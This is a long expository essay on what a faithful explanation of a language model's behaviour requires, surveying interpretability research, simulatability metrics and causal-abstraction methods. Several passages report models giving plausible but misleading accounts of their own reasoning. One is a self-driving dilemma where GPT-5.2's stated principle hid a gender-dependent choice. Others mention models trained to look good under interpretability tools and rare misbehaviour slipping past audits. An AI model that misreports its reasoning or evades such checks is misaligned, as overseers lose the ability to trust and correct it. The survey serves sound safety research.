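# What a Faithful Explanation of a Large Language Model's Behaviour Requires

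## What an explanation of a language model must do

An explanation of a large language model's behaviour is an account of why the model behaved as it did. It is faithful to the degree that it correctly describes what produced the behaviour. A doctor or a court may want an explanation before relying on a model's output, and a developer may want one to find a fault. Safety researchers also want explanations because training can leave a model with a goal its developers did not want. The field that tries to supply them is called "interpretability" or "explainable AI". In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) reviewed more than 110 explanation methods and found no consensus on how to measure faithfulness (NLP is natural language processing, the study of programs that handle text).

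### How a model produces text

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text. Its behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, so that the list for "cold" can represent an illness in one sentence and the weather in another, and then transforms each list separately. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token and adds it to the text. It repeats this process a hundred or more times to write a paragraph.

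Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shows the scale involved. The company published the model's weights in July 2026, and Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) described it as the largest model yet released for anyone to download. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers and 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active at a time. Each activation is a list of 7,168 numbers, according to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), an engineering paper on running the model efficiently. At one activation per token per layer, processing a 500-token medical note produces about 333 million numbers before the first word of the answer appears.

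A language model's weights start out random. During training, the model predicts the next token in passages of human text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Developers then train the model further on example answers and on ratings of its own answers, until it behaves as an assistant should. Nobody sets the weights by hand or decides what a particular weight is for, and any rules the model has come to follow exist only in the weights.

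Having all of a model's weights is not the same as having an explanation. An engineer with the weights of Kimi K3 and enough hardware can run the model on any input and follow every multiplication. But "these 2.8 trillion numbers, applied to this text, give this answer" is true of every answer the model could produce, so it does not explain this particular one. An explanation has to pick out what matters for that answer and describe it in terms a person can reason with. Lyu and colleagues contrast the layers of a neural network, which cannot be read directly as rules, with a decision tree, an older kind of program in which every branching point is a rule that a person can read.

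### What there is to explain

Suppose a model reads a loan application and answers "reject". Someone who asks why may want to know which parts of the application mattered, such as the income line or the postcode. They may instead want to know what computation the model performed, for instance whether it used the postcode to estimate the applicant's wealth or to guess their race. Or they may want to know the model's goal, which could be to forecast repayment accurately or to give the sort of answer its raters used to reward.

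People often treat these questions as one, but an answer to one can leave the others unanswered. "The postcode mattered" is compatible with both computations, and each computation is compatible with either aim. Safety researchers care most about the question of aims, which is also the hardest to make precise. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) calls a system aligned when it is "trying" to behave as its developer intends, and keeps the quotation marks around "trying".

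Researchers can often show that a model's activations contain some piece of information, such as the applicant's sex, but this does not show that the model used it. Lyu and colleagues point to experiments in which language models encoded grammatical features that were irrelevant to the task. They separate what information a model encodes from why it made a prediction, and they count only work on the causes of predictions as explanation in their sense. That seems right, because information found inside a model is only a possible reason for a prediction until someone shows that it affected the prediction.

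### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard definitions of faithfulness and plausibility come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg's example is a system with an extra component trained on human-written reasons to explain the system's decisions. This training will make the component good at producing what a person would have said, but it doesn't connect what the component writes to how the system decided.

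A chatbot asked to justify its answer is in much the same position. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue that training on human text and human feedback makes models good at giving plausible accounts of themselves, and that the demand for friendly products strengthens this tendency. They regard improving faithfulness as an open problem.

A plausible but unfaithful explanation can be worse than none. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. Without the explanation, the judge would know that the grounds for the prediction were unknown and could give it less weight. The false explanation removes that caution and leads the defence to argue against reasoning the model did not use. Explanations can also be designed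 to mislead. Lyu and colleagues cite experiments on predicting reoffending, college admission and credit in which a model relied on race or gender while an unfaithful explanation hid this from users. In medicine, Agarwal and colleagues expect patients to be wrongly treated and harmed if doctors accept such explanations unchecked. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) describes the general danger as unsupported confidence in models.

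The argument assumes that somebody acts on the explanation. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues complain in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* that people often generate explanations and then discard them, and an unused explanation can't mislead anyone. So "worse than none" applies only where the reader's trust depends on the explanation, but those are the settings for which people want explanations.

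Jacovi and Goldberg reject human judgment as a test of whether an explanation is faithful, arguing that a person who could tell whether the explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human judges measure plausibility instead. Checking whether explanations improve people's decisions does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlighting looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, although every highlight misrepresented what the model had relied on.

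Their other lasting proposal is to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so for some input it will come apart from what the model does, and a determined critic can always find that input. Jacovi and Goldberg call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask for ways to say when an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. Progress on that has been slow. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) observes that most work still defines faithfulness informally, and offers a stricter definition for explanations that score the importance of parts of the input. It begins by fixing a set of interventions, that is, deliberate changes to the model's input or internal state, and a tolerance for error. The explanation is then faithful if two conditions hold:

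- its scores predict, within the tolerance, what the interventions do to the model's output;
- the model's training covered inputs or states altered in the way that the interventions alter them.

The second condition is demanding because deleting words from a sentence often produces text unlike anything in ordinary training data. On this definition, the model's behaviour on such text cannot establish that an explanation is faithful.

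### Four further requirements

Faithfulness comes first because the other things people want from explanations depend on it. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) describes trust and accountability as goals that depend on more basic properties, including faithfulness, and criticises the habit of listing the goals and properties as equals. But a faithful explanation can still be useless, so a general method has to meet four more requirements.

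Human interpretability is the requirement that a person can understand and use the explanation. One can test this by checking whether the intended reader, given only the explanation, could say what about the case would have had to be different for the answer to change. The result depends largely on who that reader is, since a researcher and a nurse need different things. In his chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Christoph Molnar describes comprehensibility as hard to define or measure and extremely important to get right.

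An explanation should be objective, meaning that the verdict on it does not depend on who produces or judges it. Two teams that independently apply the same method to the same behaviour should report the same thing, but often they would not. Anwar and colleagues cite a study in which several methods for finding human concepts inside a model gave conflicting explanations of the same output, depending on which examples the researchers had used to define the concepts. Molnar notes that some methods draw random samples and so return a different explanation on each run. Researchers cannot settle such disagreements by checking against the true explanation, because real data do not come with one.

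Scalability requires the method to stay practical for large models, long transcripts and many behaviours. One test is how much computation it would take to explain ten thousand answers from the largest model in use. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, reports that many methods need extensive computation or repeated runs of the model, and that explanations of single tokens or layers often become impractical at hundreds of billions of weights when time or computing power is short. Kimi K3 has several times that number of weights.

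Expressiveness requires that the form of explanation can describe whatever the model is actually doing, however strange. Molnar uses "expressive power" for the language in which a method gives its explanations, such as if-then rules, weighted sums or ordinary prose. A method that can only rank the input's words will return a ranking regardless of what the model is doing. Expressiveness is the easiest requirement to overlook, because an explanation that lacks it looks the same as one that has it.

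### One patient, four explanations

An invented case shows how these requirements conflict. A hospital uses a language model to read the notes that nurses write when patients arrive in the emergency department. One note describes a 58-year-old man with chest discomfort, a normal ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) and no earlier heart trouble. The model rates him "low risk". Suppose it does so mainly because the note is short. In the training data, nurses wrote short notes about patients who had little wrong with them, so the model learned to associate short notes with low risk. The normal ECG contributed only a little to the rating. Nobody at the hospital knows this, and the doctor on duty asks for an explanation.

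The first explanation is the note itself with the influential words "normal", "ECG" and "no" highlighted. It is easy to produce, and the doctor can take it in at a glance. It is partly right, but it cannot show the main cause, which is the note's length, because it can only highlight words. The usual check is to delete the highlighted words and see whether the answer changes, but that is unreliable here. Deleting "normal ECG" removes a reassuring fact, which should raise the rating, but it also shortens the note, which lowers it. The two effects may nearly cancel, and the hospital would then wrongly conclude that the ECG had played no part. Highlighting is also only moderately objective, since a fixed method may return the same words every time, but another method may well pick different ones.

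The second explanation is a sentence that the model writes when asked: "The ECG is normal and the patient has no history of heart disease." It is the most convincing of the four explanations and the least faithful. An English sentence could have expressed the truth, so the form is not at fault. The explanation is also not very objective, because rewording the question may produce a different reason, and two readers can disagree about whether a given reason fits what the model does in other cases.

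The third is a diagram of 5,000 internal connections. Researchers have traced which parts of the model fed into the rating and confirmed, by switching connections off, that these ones carry most of the effect. One part of the diagram registers length, but the doctor will never find it, and a specialist might need weeks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, notes that such a diagram, called a "circuit", can be faithful and still too large to understand. Two specialists would probably agree about the connections but disagree about what to call them. Researchers may also need a new diagram for the next patient.

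The last candidate explanation is the model's full weights. They leave nothing out, and everyone who downloads them gets the same file, but they are useless to the doctor. Scalability is an odd case here because the file is easy to copy, but nobody can read and understand it.

| Explanation | Faithfulness | Human interpretability | Objectivity | Scalability | Expressiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
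| Highlighted words | Partial | High | Partial | High | Low |
| One-sentence reason | Low | High | Low | High | High |
| Diagram of 5,000 connections | High for the part it covers | Very low | Partial | Low | High |
| Full weights | Complete | None | Complete | Cheap to copy, impossible to read | Complete |

No row does well in every column, and the obvious fixes create other problems. The researchers could make the diagram readable by keeping only its twenty strongest connections, but that would omit much of what produced the rating. They could also ask another model to summarize the diagram in words, but they would then have to check whether the summary was faithful.

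How much of this is unavoidable? Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four things cannot all hold together: a complex environment, good performance by the AI, an explanation that people can read, and complete faithfulness. By complete faithfulness they mean that a program could compute the AI's output probabilities, to any desired precision, from the explanation and the input alone. Readability is hard to define mathematically, so they work with length instead, reasoning that no one can read and remember an explanation beyond a certain size. Their result, leaving aside terms of logarithmic order or smaller, is

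L + P ≥ K

where L is the length of the explanation and P is the expected logarithm of the AI's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the right outputs. K measures the complexity of the environment: it is the length of the shortest program that would turn the input into the right output, averaged over cases. If the environment is complex then K is large. A good AI has a small P. The explanation must therefore be long.

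Suzuki and Wang conclude that one should give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for the application. Jacovi and Goldberg had argued the same informally, but the conclusion settles less about the patient's case than it may seem to. K can never be much larger than the output, so the inequality limits explanations of a model that writes long texts but hardly limits explanations of one that only answers "low risk" or "high risk". It also applies to explanations of what a model would do on every input, whereas the doctor asked about one rating. A fifth explanation, "chiefly because the note is short", would be brief, readable and largely faithful, and no theorem rules it out. But the hospital has no dependable way to find that explanation, or to tell that it, rather than the one about the ECG, is true.

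### The position in 2024

In September 2024, Anwar and colleagues listed 18 challenges in making language models safe. One was that tools for explaining these models "Are Absent or Lack Faithfulness".

Anwar and colleagues rank one difficulty as perhaps the most critical: every method assumes that models work in some particular way, and the assumption is often dubious. Some early methods treated a network as roughly linear near a given input, so that each part of the input contributed separately to the output. Later theoretical work proved that popular methods of this family can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. Other researchers assumed that individual neurons, the smallest units of a network, each stand for one thing, and then found that many respond to several unrelated things. Anwar and colleagues also question the assumptions behind newer work. It was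 unclear to them how far models contain separable circuits for separate tasks, or how far natural language can capture a model's reasoning. They add that a model may rely on concepts that people do not have.

Anwar and colleagues complain that researchers have repeatedly introduced methods with persuasive case studies and theoretical justifications, only for others to show, once the methods were popular, that they failed basic tests of usefulness or did no better than a random baseline. In a recent example, researchers used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to describe what individual neurons in a language model respond to. On closer testing, the descriptions had high error rates and did not, on the whole, faithfully explain that model's behaviour. Anwar and colleagues say they want to show how hard the problem is, not to fault the earlier work. The pattern is still a reason to discount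 any method whose evidence consists of examples that its inventors selected.

Anwar and colleagues also worried that if developers train a model to look good under an interpretability method, the method may stop detecting bad behaviour that the model still has. Researchers had found circuits that accounted for 95 per cent or more of the variation in a model's behaviour only in what they call "highly toy problems", such as modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of a clock face. For tasks of any real complexity, they knew of no good method that gave explanations both faithful and that complete with a reasonable amount of resources.

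### Five views of what would do better

Researchers disagree about what would meet these requirements and where explanations should come from. Some consider an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This property is called counterfactual simulatability, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) adopts it as its guiding principle. Others think that prediction is not enough, and that a faithful explanation must describe the mechanism inside the model that produced the behaviour. A third group looks to the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and argues that this text can explain the answer when the model actually depends on it. A fourth group trains a second model to translate the first one's activations into words. A fifth view, represented by *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, is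 that developers should build models to be explainable from the outset instead of starting with a finished model and trying to explain it.

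## The view that a faithful explanation predicts behaviour

People usually want a decision explained so that they know what to expect from the next one. Suppose a model that screens job applicants rejects someone and explains that it considered experience and ignored gender. A recruiter will then expect it to reject an applicant of the other gender who is otherwise identical. Mayne, Kang and colleagues, who use a similar example, argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that an explanation is faithful to the extent that it helps an observer make such predictions correctly. The second applicant's application is a counterfactual, a variant of the original input that shows what the model would have done if the input had been different.

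The great advantage of this view is that anyone can check the result by running the model on the second application and seeing whether the recruiter's prediction was right. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that human judges can't see the model's true reasoning therefore doesn't apply. The test doesn't require access to the model's weights, and it works whether the explanation is a set of highlighted words or a paragraph of prose. It is scored by counting right and wrong predictions, so the score doesn't depend on how convincing anyone found the explanation.

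In the hospital example, the model cited the normal ECG as the reason for its "low risk" rating, but the main cause was the shortness of the note. A doctor who believed this explanation would expect the same rating if the nurse had recorded the same findings at greater length. If the model then rated the risk higher, the doctor could tell that the explanation was unfaithful without looking inside the model.

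Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) argue in *ALMANACS* that a completely faithful explanation of all of a model's behaviour would allow accurate predictions on new inputs, so an explanation that doesn't help with prediction must be inaccurate or incomplete. But an explanation could help with prediction and still be wrong about what causes the behaviour. Most of the dispute over this view is about how much this possibility matters.

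### From user studies to language models

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed two tests with human subjects. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and are asked to predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and are asked what change to the input would produce a different one.

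Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first human tests that isolated the effect of the explanations. They replaced the second task with one easier to score, where the person predicts the model's output on an edited input. In earlier studies, people could often predict the output without understanding the model, either because the explanation gave it away or because they gave the correct answer and the model was usually correct. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of right and wrong model outputs, and measured each person's accuracy before and after showing the explanations.

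The subjects were 32 undergraduates, who worked with film reviews or income records. Only two of the five explanation methods clearly helped in any of the tests. LIME, which approximates a model near one input by a weighted sum of features, raised the students' accuracy on the income records by 11 points. A method that compares the input with typical examples raised their accuracy on edited inputs by almost 10 points. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

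Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the test to explanations that language models write in prose. GPT-4, for instance, answered that a BLT (a bacon sandwich) is hard to get in Casablanca because most Moroccans are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. This explanation was factually sound but misleading about the model. A reader would infer from it that GPT-4 also considers pork belly hard to find in Casablanca, but GPT-4 answered "no" when asked whether it is.

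Chen and colleagues scored explanations on precision, the share of counterfactuals on which the model did what a reader would infer from the explanation. They left out counterfactuals about which the explanation implied nothing. A separate score, generality, measured how varied the remaining counterfactuals were. Precision was about 80% on yes/no questions, where random guessing scores 50%. Precision had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how plausible people found the explanations, so training a model to write explanations that people like may not improve precision. High precision also doesn't show that an explanation helped, because a reader who saw only the question and the answer might have predicted 80% of the counterfactuals too.

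Mills and colleagues included that comparison in their benchmark. They wrote yes/no questions on twelve safety-related topics, such as power seeking and hiring decisions, and chose questions without an objectively correct answer so that knowing the subject would not be enough to predict the model. GPT-4 saw ten similar questions with the model's answers, either with or without explanations, and then predicted the model's answer to a new question. Averaged over the topics, none of the four explanation methods they tested did better than no explanation. GPT-4's predictions did improve when the researchers supplied explanations they knew to be true, so it could make use of good explanations. The models under study were small even for 2023, with 3 and 7 billion weights, so the null result is weak evidence about the much more capable models that came later.

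### How the measurement works

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* combines the comparison with no explanation and the prose explanations of large models. The procedure has five steps:

1. The model under study (the "reference model") answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a counterfactual, a similar question with a few details changed.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the original question, the reference model's answer and the counterfactual, and predicts how the reference model will answer the counterfactual.
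4. The predictor makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation in view.
5. The reference model answers the counterfactual, and the researchers score both predictions.

Over many questions this gives two accuracies, which the researchers combine into the normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

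Suppose a predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% of the time with them. The gain is 0.06 and the largest possible gain is 0.20, so the NSG is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30. This means the explanations removed a net 30% of the predictor's errors. The same gain from a starting accuracy of 60% would give an NSG of only 0.15. An NSG of 1 means every prediction was correct with the explanations, and a negative NSG means the predictor did better without them.

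Much depends on how the counterfactuals are produced in step 2. Some earlier researchers inserted random words into the input, which makes the text unnatural. Others used a language model to write new questions, which can stray too far from the original. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a model's explanation of why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea gave the weight of each, and the counterfactual question was whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation isn't enough to predict the model's answer, because it contains nothing about dollar bills. Mayne and colleagues instead took their counterfactuals from existing tables of data. They turned each row, such as a patient's record, into a short description and paired it with another real row that differed in at most two features.

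### What the measurements show

The researchers tested 18 models, including the leading ones of late 2025, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. The topics included heart disease, diabetes, employees leaving their jobs, and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Five models served as predictors, and four of them were also among the 18 tested. Explanations improved prediction for all 18 models, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. The table gives results for some of the models, averaged over the five predictors. Its last column gives the share of explanations that were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors were wrong when given the explanation.

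| Reference model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Very small models gave the worst explanations, but there was no clear trend beyond a modest size. Gemma 3 4B, which has only four billion weights, had the highest NSG, at 36.5%. NSG varied more between subjects than between most models, averaging 43% on diabetes and 6% on the moral dilemmas. Some models scored well below zero on the dilemmas, which means their explanations made the predictors less accurate.

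An explanation can mislead readers about what a model will do. In one dilemma, four men would die if a car continued straight, and four women would die if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. A reader would expect it to continue straight whoever was in the road. When the researchers swapped the genders, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Its explanation did not mention gender. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved the same way on this question.

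This failure is not typical. In the task of predicting a person's income, highly misleading explanations became more common when the person's education or occupation was changed, but not when sex, race or age was. The researchers conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the facts relevant to the task, and see little sign that the models are hiding social bias. Randomness in the models' answers is not the main problem either, because someone who knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer to every question would have reached an NSG of about 78%, more than twice what its explanations achieved.

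### Training models to be predictable

If a test can score explanations automatically, developers can also train on the score. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this for the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In their main experiment they planted a hint in each question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. The counterfactual was the same question without the hint. Training then went as follows:

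1. The model answers both versions of the question.
2. A simulator, another language model, reads the reasoning from the hinted version and predicts the answer to the version without the hint.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator gets it right.
4. Training makes the reasoning that led to right predictions more probable and the reasoning that led to wrong ones less probable.

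The training penalizes the model for reasoning that misrepresents whether it followed a hint, but not for following one. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut and added that they thought it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed and reasoned that the offence was minor. After training, it reasoned that the act was inconsiderate and that it would otherwise have answered "yes". It then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". A simulator that reads this can tell what the model would have answered without the user's opinion.

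Training raised the simulator's score on hinted questions by about 35 points. The score combines how often the simulator detects that a hint changed the answer and how often it correctly finds that a hint had no effect. On one dataset, the simulator detected 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% after, with few false alarms. Hase and Potts also trained models on ordinary counterfactuals, in which a language model changed the question, for example to ask about a gas mixture instead of a mineral mixture. The improvement on these was about 2 points.

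Several things probably explain the difference. The 2 points are plain accuracy, so the two numbers are on different scales. There was also less to gain on ordinary questions, where about three quarters of the reasoning already led to correct predictions before training. Most importantly, a planted hint makes it obvious what the reasoning has left out, and one added sentence can supply it. Nearly all of the rewrites succeeded for hinted questions, but the success rate for ordinary ones never exceeded 70 to 80%, since no single sentence settles what a model will answer about a different mixture.

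Even the 2 points did not all come from better explanations. On two of the four datasets, a simulator that saw only the model's answers also improved, because training had made those answers more consistent and therefore easier to guess. The training carried over to new hints in favour of an answer, but it hardly helped with hints against one, and Hase and Potts saw no transfer between hinted and ordinary questions. Their models seem to have learned something closer to a habit of reporting a certain kind of influence than to a general ability to explain themselves.

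Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, train on broader statements. They ask a model how it handles a class of requests, such as those that encourage discrimination, and separately record how it responds to particular requests in that class. When the two disagree, either "explanation training" adjusts the stated rule to fit the behaviour, or "behaviour training" adjusts the behaviour to fit the rule.

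The researchers first tested explanation training on a task where they knew the correct explanation. A model learned to produce flips of 100 named coins, each with its own bias, and then had to state the biases. For coins held out of the consistency training, the share of variation in the coins' behaviour explained by the stated biases rose from 24% to 64%. The researchers then studied refusals in a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Another model read Llama's stated rules and wrote requests that Llama should refuse under those rules. Llama refused 36% of them before training and 92% afterwards. On a separate set of borderline requests, the NSG rose from −0.09 to 0.81.

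Behaviour training cut the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful answers from 15% to 0.5%, but it left the model's NSG at −0.29 and made its stated rules no more informative. A more basic problem was that, without safeguards, models drifted towards the rule "be safe" for every situation, which predicts almost nothing because almost any response is consistent with it. Pres and colleagues prevented this by requiring each rule to state what the model would and would not write, and by having several judges with different ethical outlooks decide whether a response followed the rule, since such judges tend to disagree when a rule is vague.

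### Right predictions for the wrong reason

An explanation can improve predictions without describing what the model did. Suppose the hospital's model bases its ratings on the length of the note, but gives the explanation "the note describes a mild case". Short notes usually do describe mild cases, so the explanation would predict most ratings correctly. Counterfactuals from real records, which Mayne and colleagues prefer for good reasons, tend to preserve this correlation. The mismatch between the explanation and the model's actual basis for its ratings shows only when the correlation breaks. If the hospital introduced a form that made every note long, for example, the ratings would change and the predictions would fail.

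A predictor can also be right without relying on the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories. Half of the test cases were classifier errors, so always naming the correct category would have scored 50%. On several datasets the predictors scored over 70% when they were given only the task and the category names. They had sorted the texts themselves and made many of the same mistakes as the classifier, and explanations added little. When the researchers replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_1", the best-scoring explanation revealed which name belonged to which label but nothing about how the classifier worked.

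NSG allows for the predictor's own ability, which also raises accuracy without explanations, but it doesn't by itself allow for explanations that help by supplying facts about the task. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, measured this effect on questions about short passages of text. A Llama model's written reasoning raised accuracy in predicting that model's other answers by 24.0 points, and in predicting different models' answers by 18.2 points on average. So about three quarters of the benefit wasn't specific to Llama. For example, the reasoning might note that the passage doesn't mention a certain office, and any competent model would decline to say when that office was founded.

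Mayne and colleagues accept that better prediction alone does not prove that an explanation gives the model's real criteria. They ran a similar control, swapping in explanations from other models that had given the same answer, and the model's own explanations did slightly better. They also compare an explanation to a method like LIME, which is designed to match a model's behaviour near one input, not to describe the computation behind it. If two explanations lead to the same predictions on every input a user will meet, the user loses nothing by believing the wrong one. This is a fair answer for a user whose inputs stay much the same, but not for the hospital with the new form. Mills and colleagues tried to guard against such cases by testing on details that had not appeared in the predictor's examples.

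### Which inputs, and which observer

NSG can be positive on some questions and negative on others. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) applied it to about a hundred questions per model on which a planted hint had changed the answer. The explanations of two recent models scored −0.08 and −0.19, although the first figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Poor scores were likely because Luo and colleagues had picked questions on which models tend to leave the real cause out of their explanations. Still, the results show that the "11 to 37%" range depends on the kind of question. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that, for unusual behaviour in open-ended conversations, explanations from models without special training gave no benefit.

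How much an explanation helps also depends on who is predicting. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the two strongest predictors gained about 5 points from explanations and the other three gained 11 or 12, because better predictors need less help. People may gain even less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. People who become much more confident but hardly more accurate will rely on the model too much. A language model doing the same task agreed with the human predictions only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues had found much better agreement between GPT-4 and people, but on the narrower question of what an explanation logically implies.

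Defenders of the view reply that the choice of inputs should depend on the use. Chen and colleagues want users and developers to decide which counterfactuals matter to them, and a hospital, for example, doesn't need predictions about trolley problems. Mayne and colleagues add that their positive result held when they changed the predictors, the wording of the prompts and the number of features that could differ. These are good answers, but they make scores less objective. Two teams will agree on a score only if they first agree on the inputs and the predictors, and a developer who chooses both can make a model's explanations look better than they are.

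### Behaviour too rare to sample

An average over sampled inputs reveals little about a model's rare behaviour. Suppose a model behaves badly on one input in 10,000. A random sample of 7,000 inputs then has about an even chance of containing no such case. If it does contain one, a single wrong prediction will hardly change the score. A model's explanations could therefore score very well while omitting the condition under which it misbehaves.

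Mayne and colleagues concede that NSG is an average-case metric that may not give enough assurance where safety is critical. They also note that their models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and leave open how the results would carry over to a model that did. Pres and colleagues expect their training to miss rare behaviours, including those that people look for when they try to break a model's safeguards. They recommend adding examples on both sides of each rule, because requests that a model would never refuse provide no evidence about when it refuses. Anyone measuring NSG could likewise include more of the inputs that are likely to cause trouble, but this requires some idea of what triggers the bad behaviour, which an auditor looking for an unknown fault may not have.

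## The view that a faithful explanation describes the internal mechanism

An explanation can predict a model's behaviour well and still be wrong about the cause, as when the hospital's model relies on the length of a note but the explanation gives the mildness of the case as the reason. Testing the explanation's predictions reveals the error only once the notes change. Someone who knew what the model computed could have identified the error before then.

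The main argument for requiring an account of the computation itself is that people can test only a tiny fraction of the inputs a model might receive, and many computations could produce any given set of results. A program that adds and one that looks up answers in a table give the same results for every sum in the table, but only the first can handle other sums. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example in a very small network, where one training update made the internal states match a chosen algorithm without changing the network's behaviour.

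### Swapping internal states

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Abstraction* that a short, readable program counts as a faithful account of a large network when each step of the program corresponds to some state inside the network, and changing that state has the effect the program predicts. They call this relation causal abstraction because the program leaves out detail but keeps the pattern of cause and effect.

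Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) illustrate the test with arithmetic in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. A network reads three digits and outputs their sum. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two digits, stores the result at a particular site, and then adds the third. To test this, a researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the state at the site, which should represent 4 + 5 = 9. The researcher then runs the network on (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6, but overwrites the site with the recorded state. The program would now compute

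9 + 3 = 12

so the network should output 12. If it outputs 6, it doesn't use the site. If it outputs 15, the site holds the sum of all three digits. An output of 9 would fit a site that holds only the first digit (4 + 2 + 3), but also one that holds only the second (1 + 5 + 3), so one swap isn't enough. There are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of them. If the outputs match on every pair, and a similar test succeeds for the site that holds the third digit, the program is an exact abstraction of the network.

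This procedure is called an interchange intervention. It gives stronger evidence than a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. A probe might find the sum of the first two digits at a site that doesn't affect the output.

Networks trained on complicated tasks will rarely match a program exactly, as *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) points out. Researchers therefore report a score called interchange intervention accuracy:

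accuracy = swaps where the network's output matches the program's / all swaps tested

If both inputs in every swap are the same, the swaps change nothing, and the score is how often the program predicts the network's ordinary output. So this view still judges explanations by their predictions, but it also requires them to predict what happens when someone changes the model's internal state. Such changes can separate causes that always occur together in real data. In the hospital example, researchers could copy the state that represents length from a run on a long note into a run on a short one. If the rating changed, they would know that length mattered, even if every short note in the records described a mild case.

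In a large model, the relevant state is usually spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search learns which directions in an activation carry this state and swaps only the part of the activation along those directions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied this technique to the language model Alpaca. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) credits this work with making swaps practical outside small, controlled networks.

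### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used the technique in *Arithmetic in the Wild* to find out how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model does an ordinary sum. Layer 18 computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. It does not move six places round a circle, as one might guess from earlier researchers' finding that its activations represent the months in a circle.

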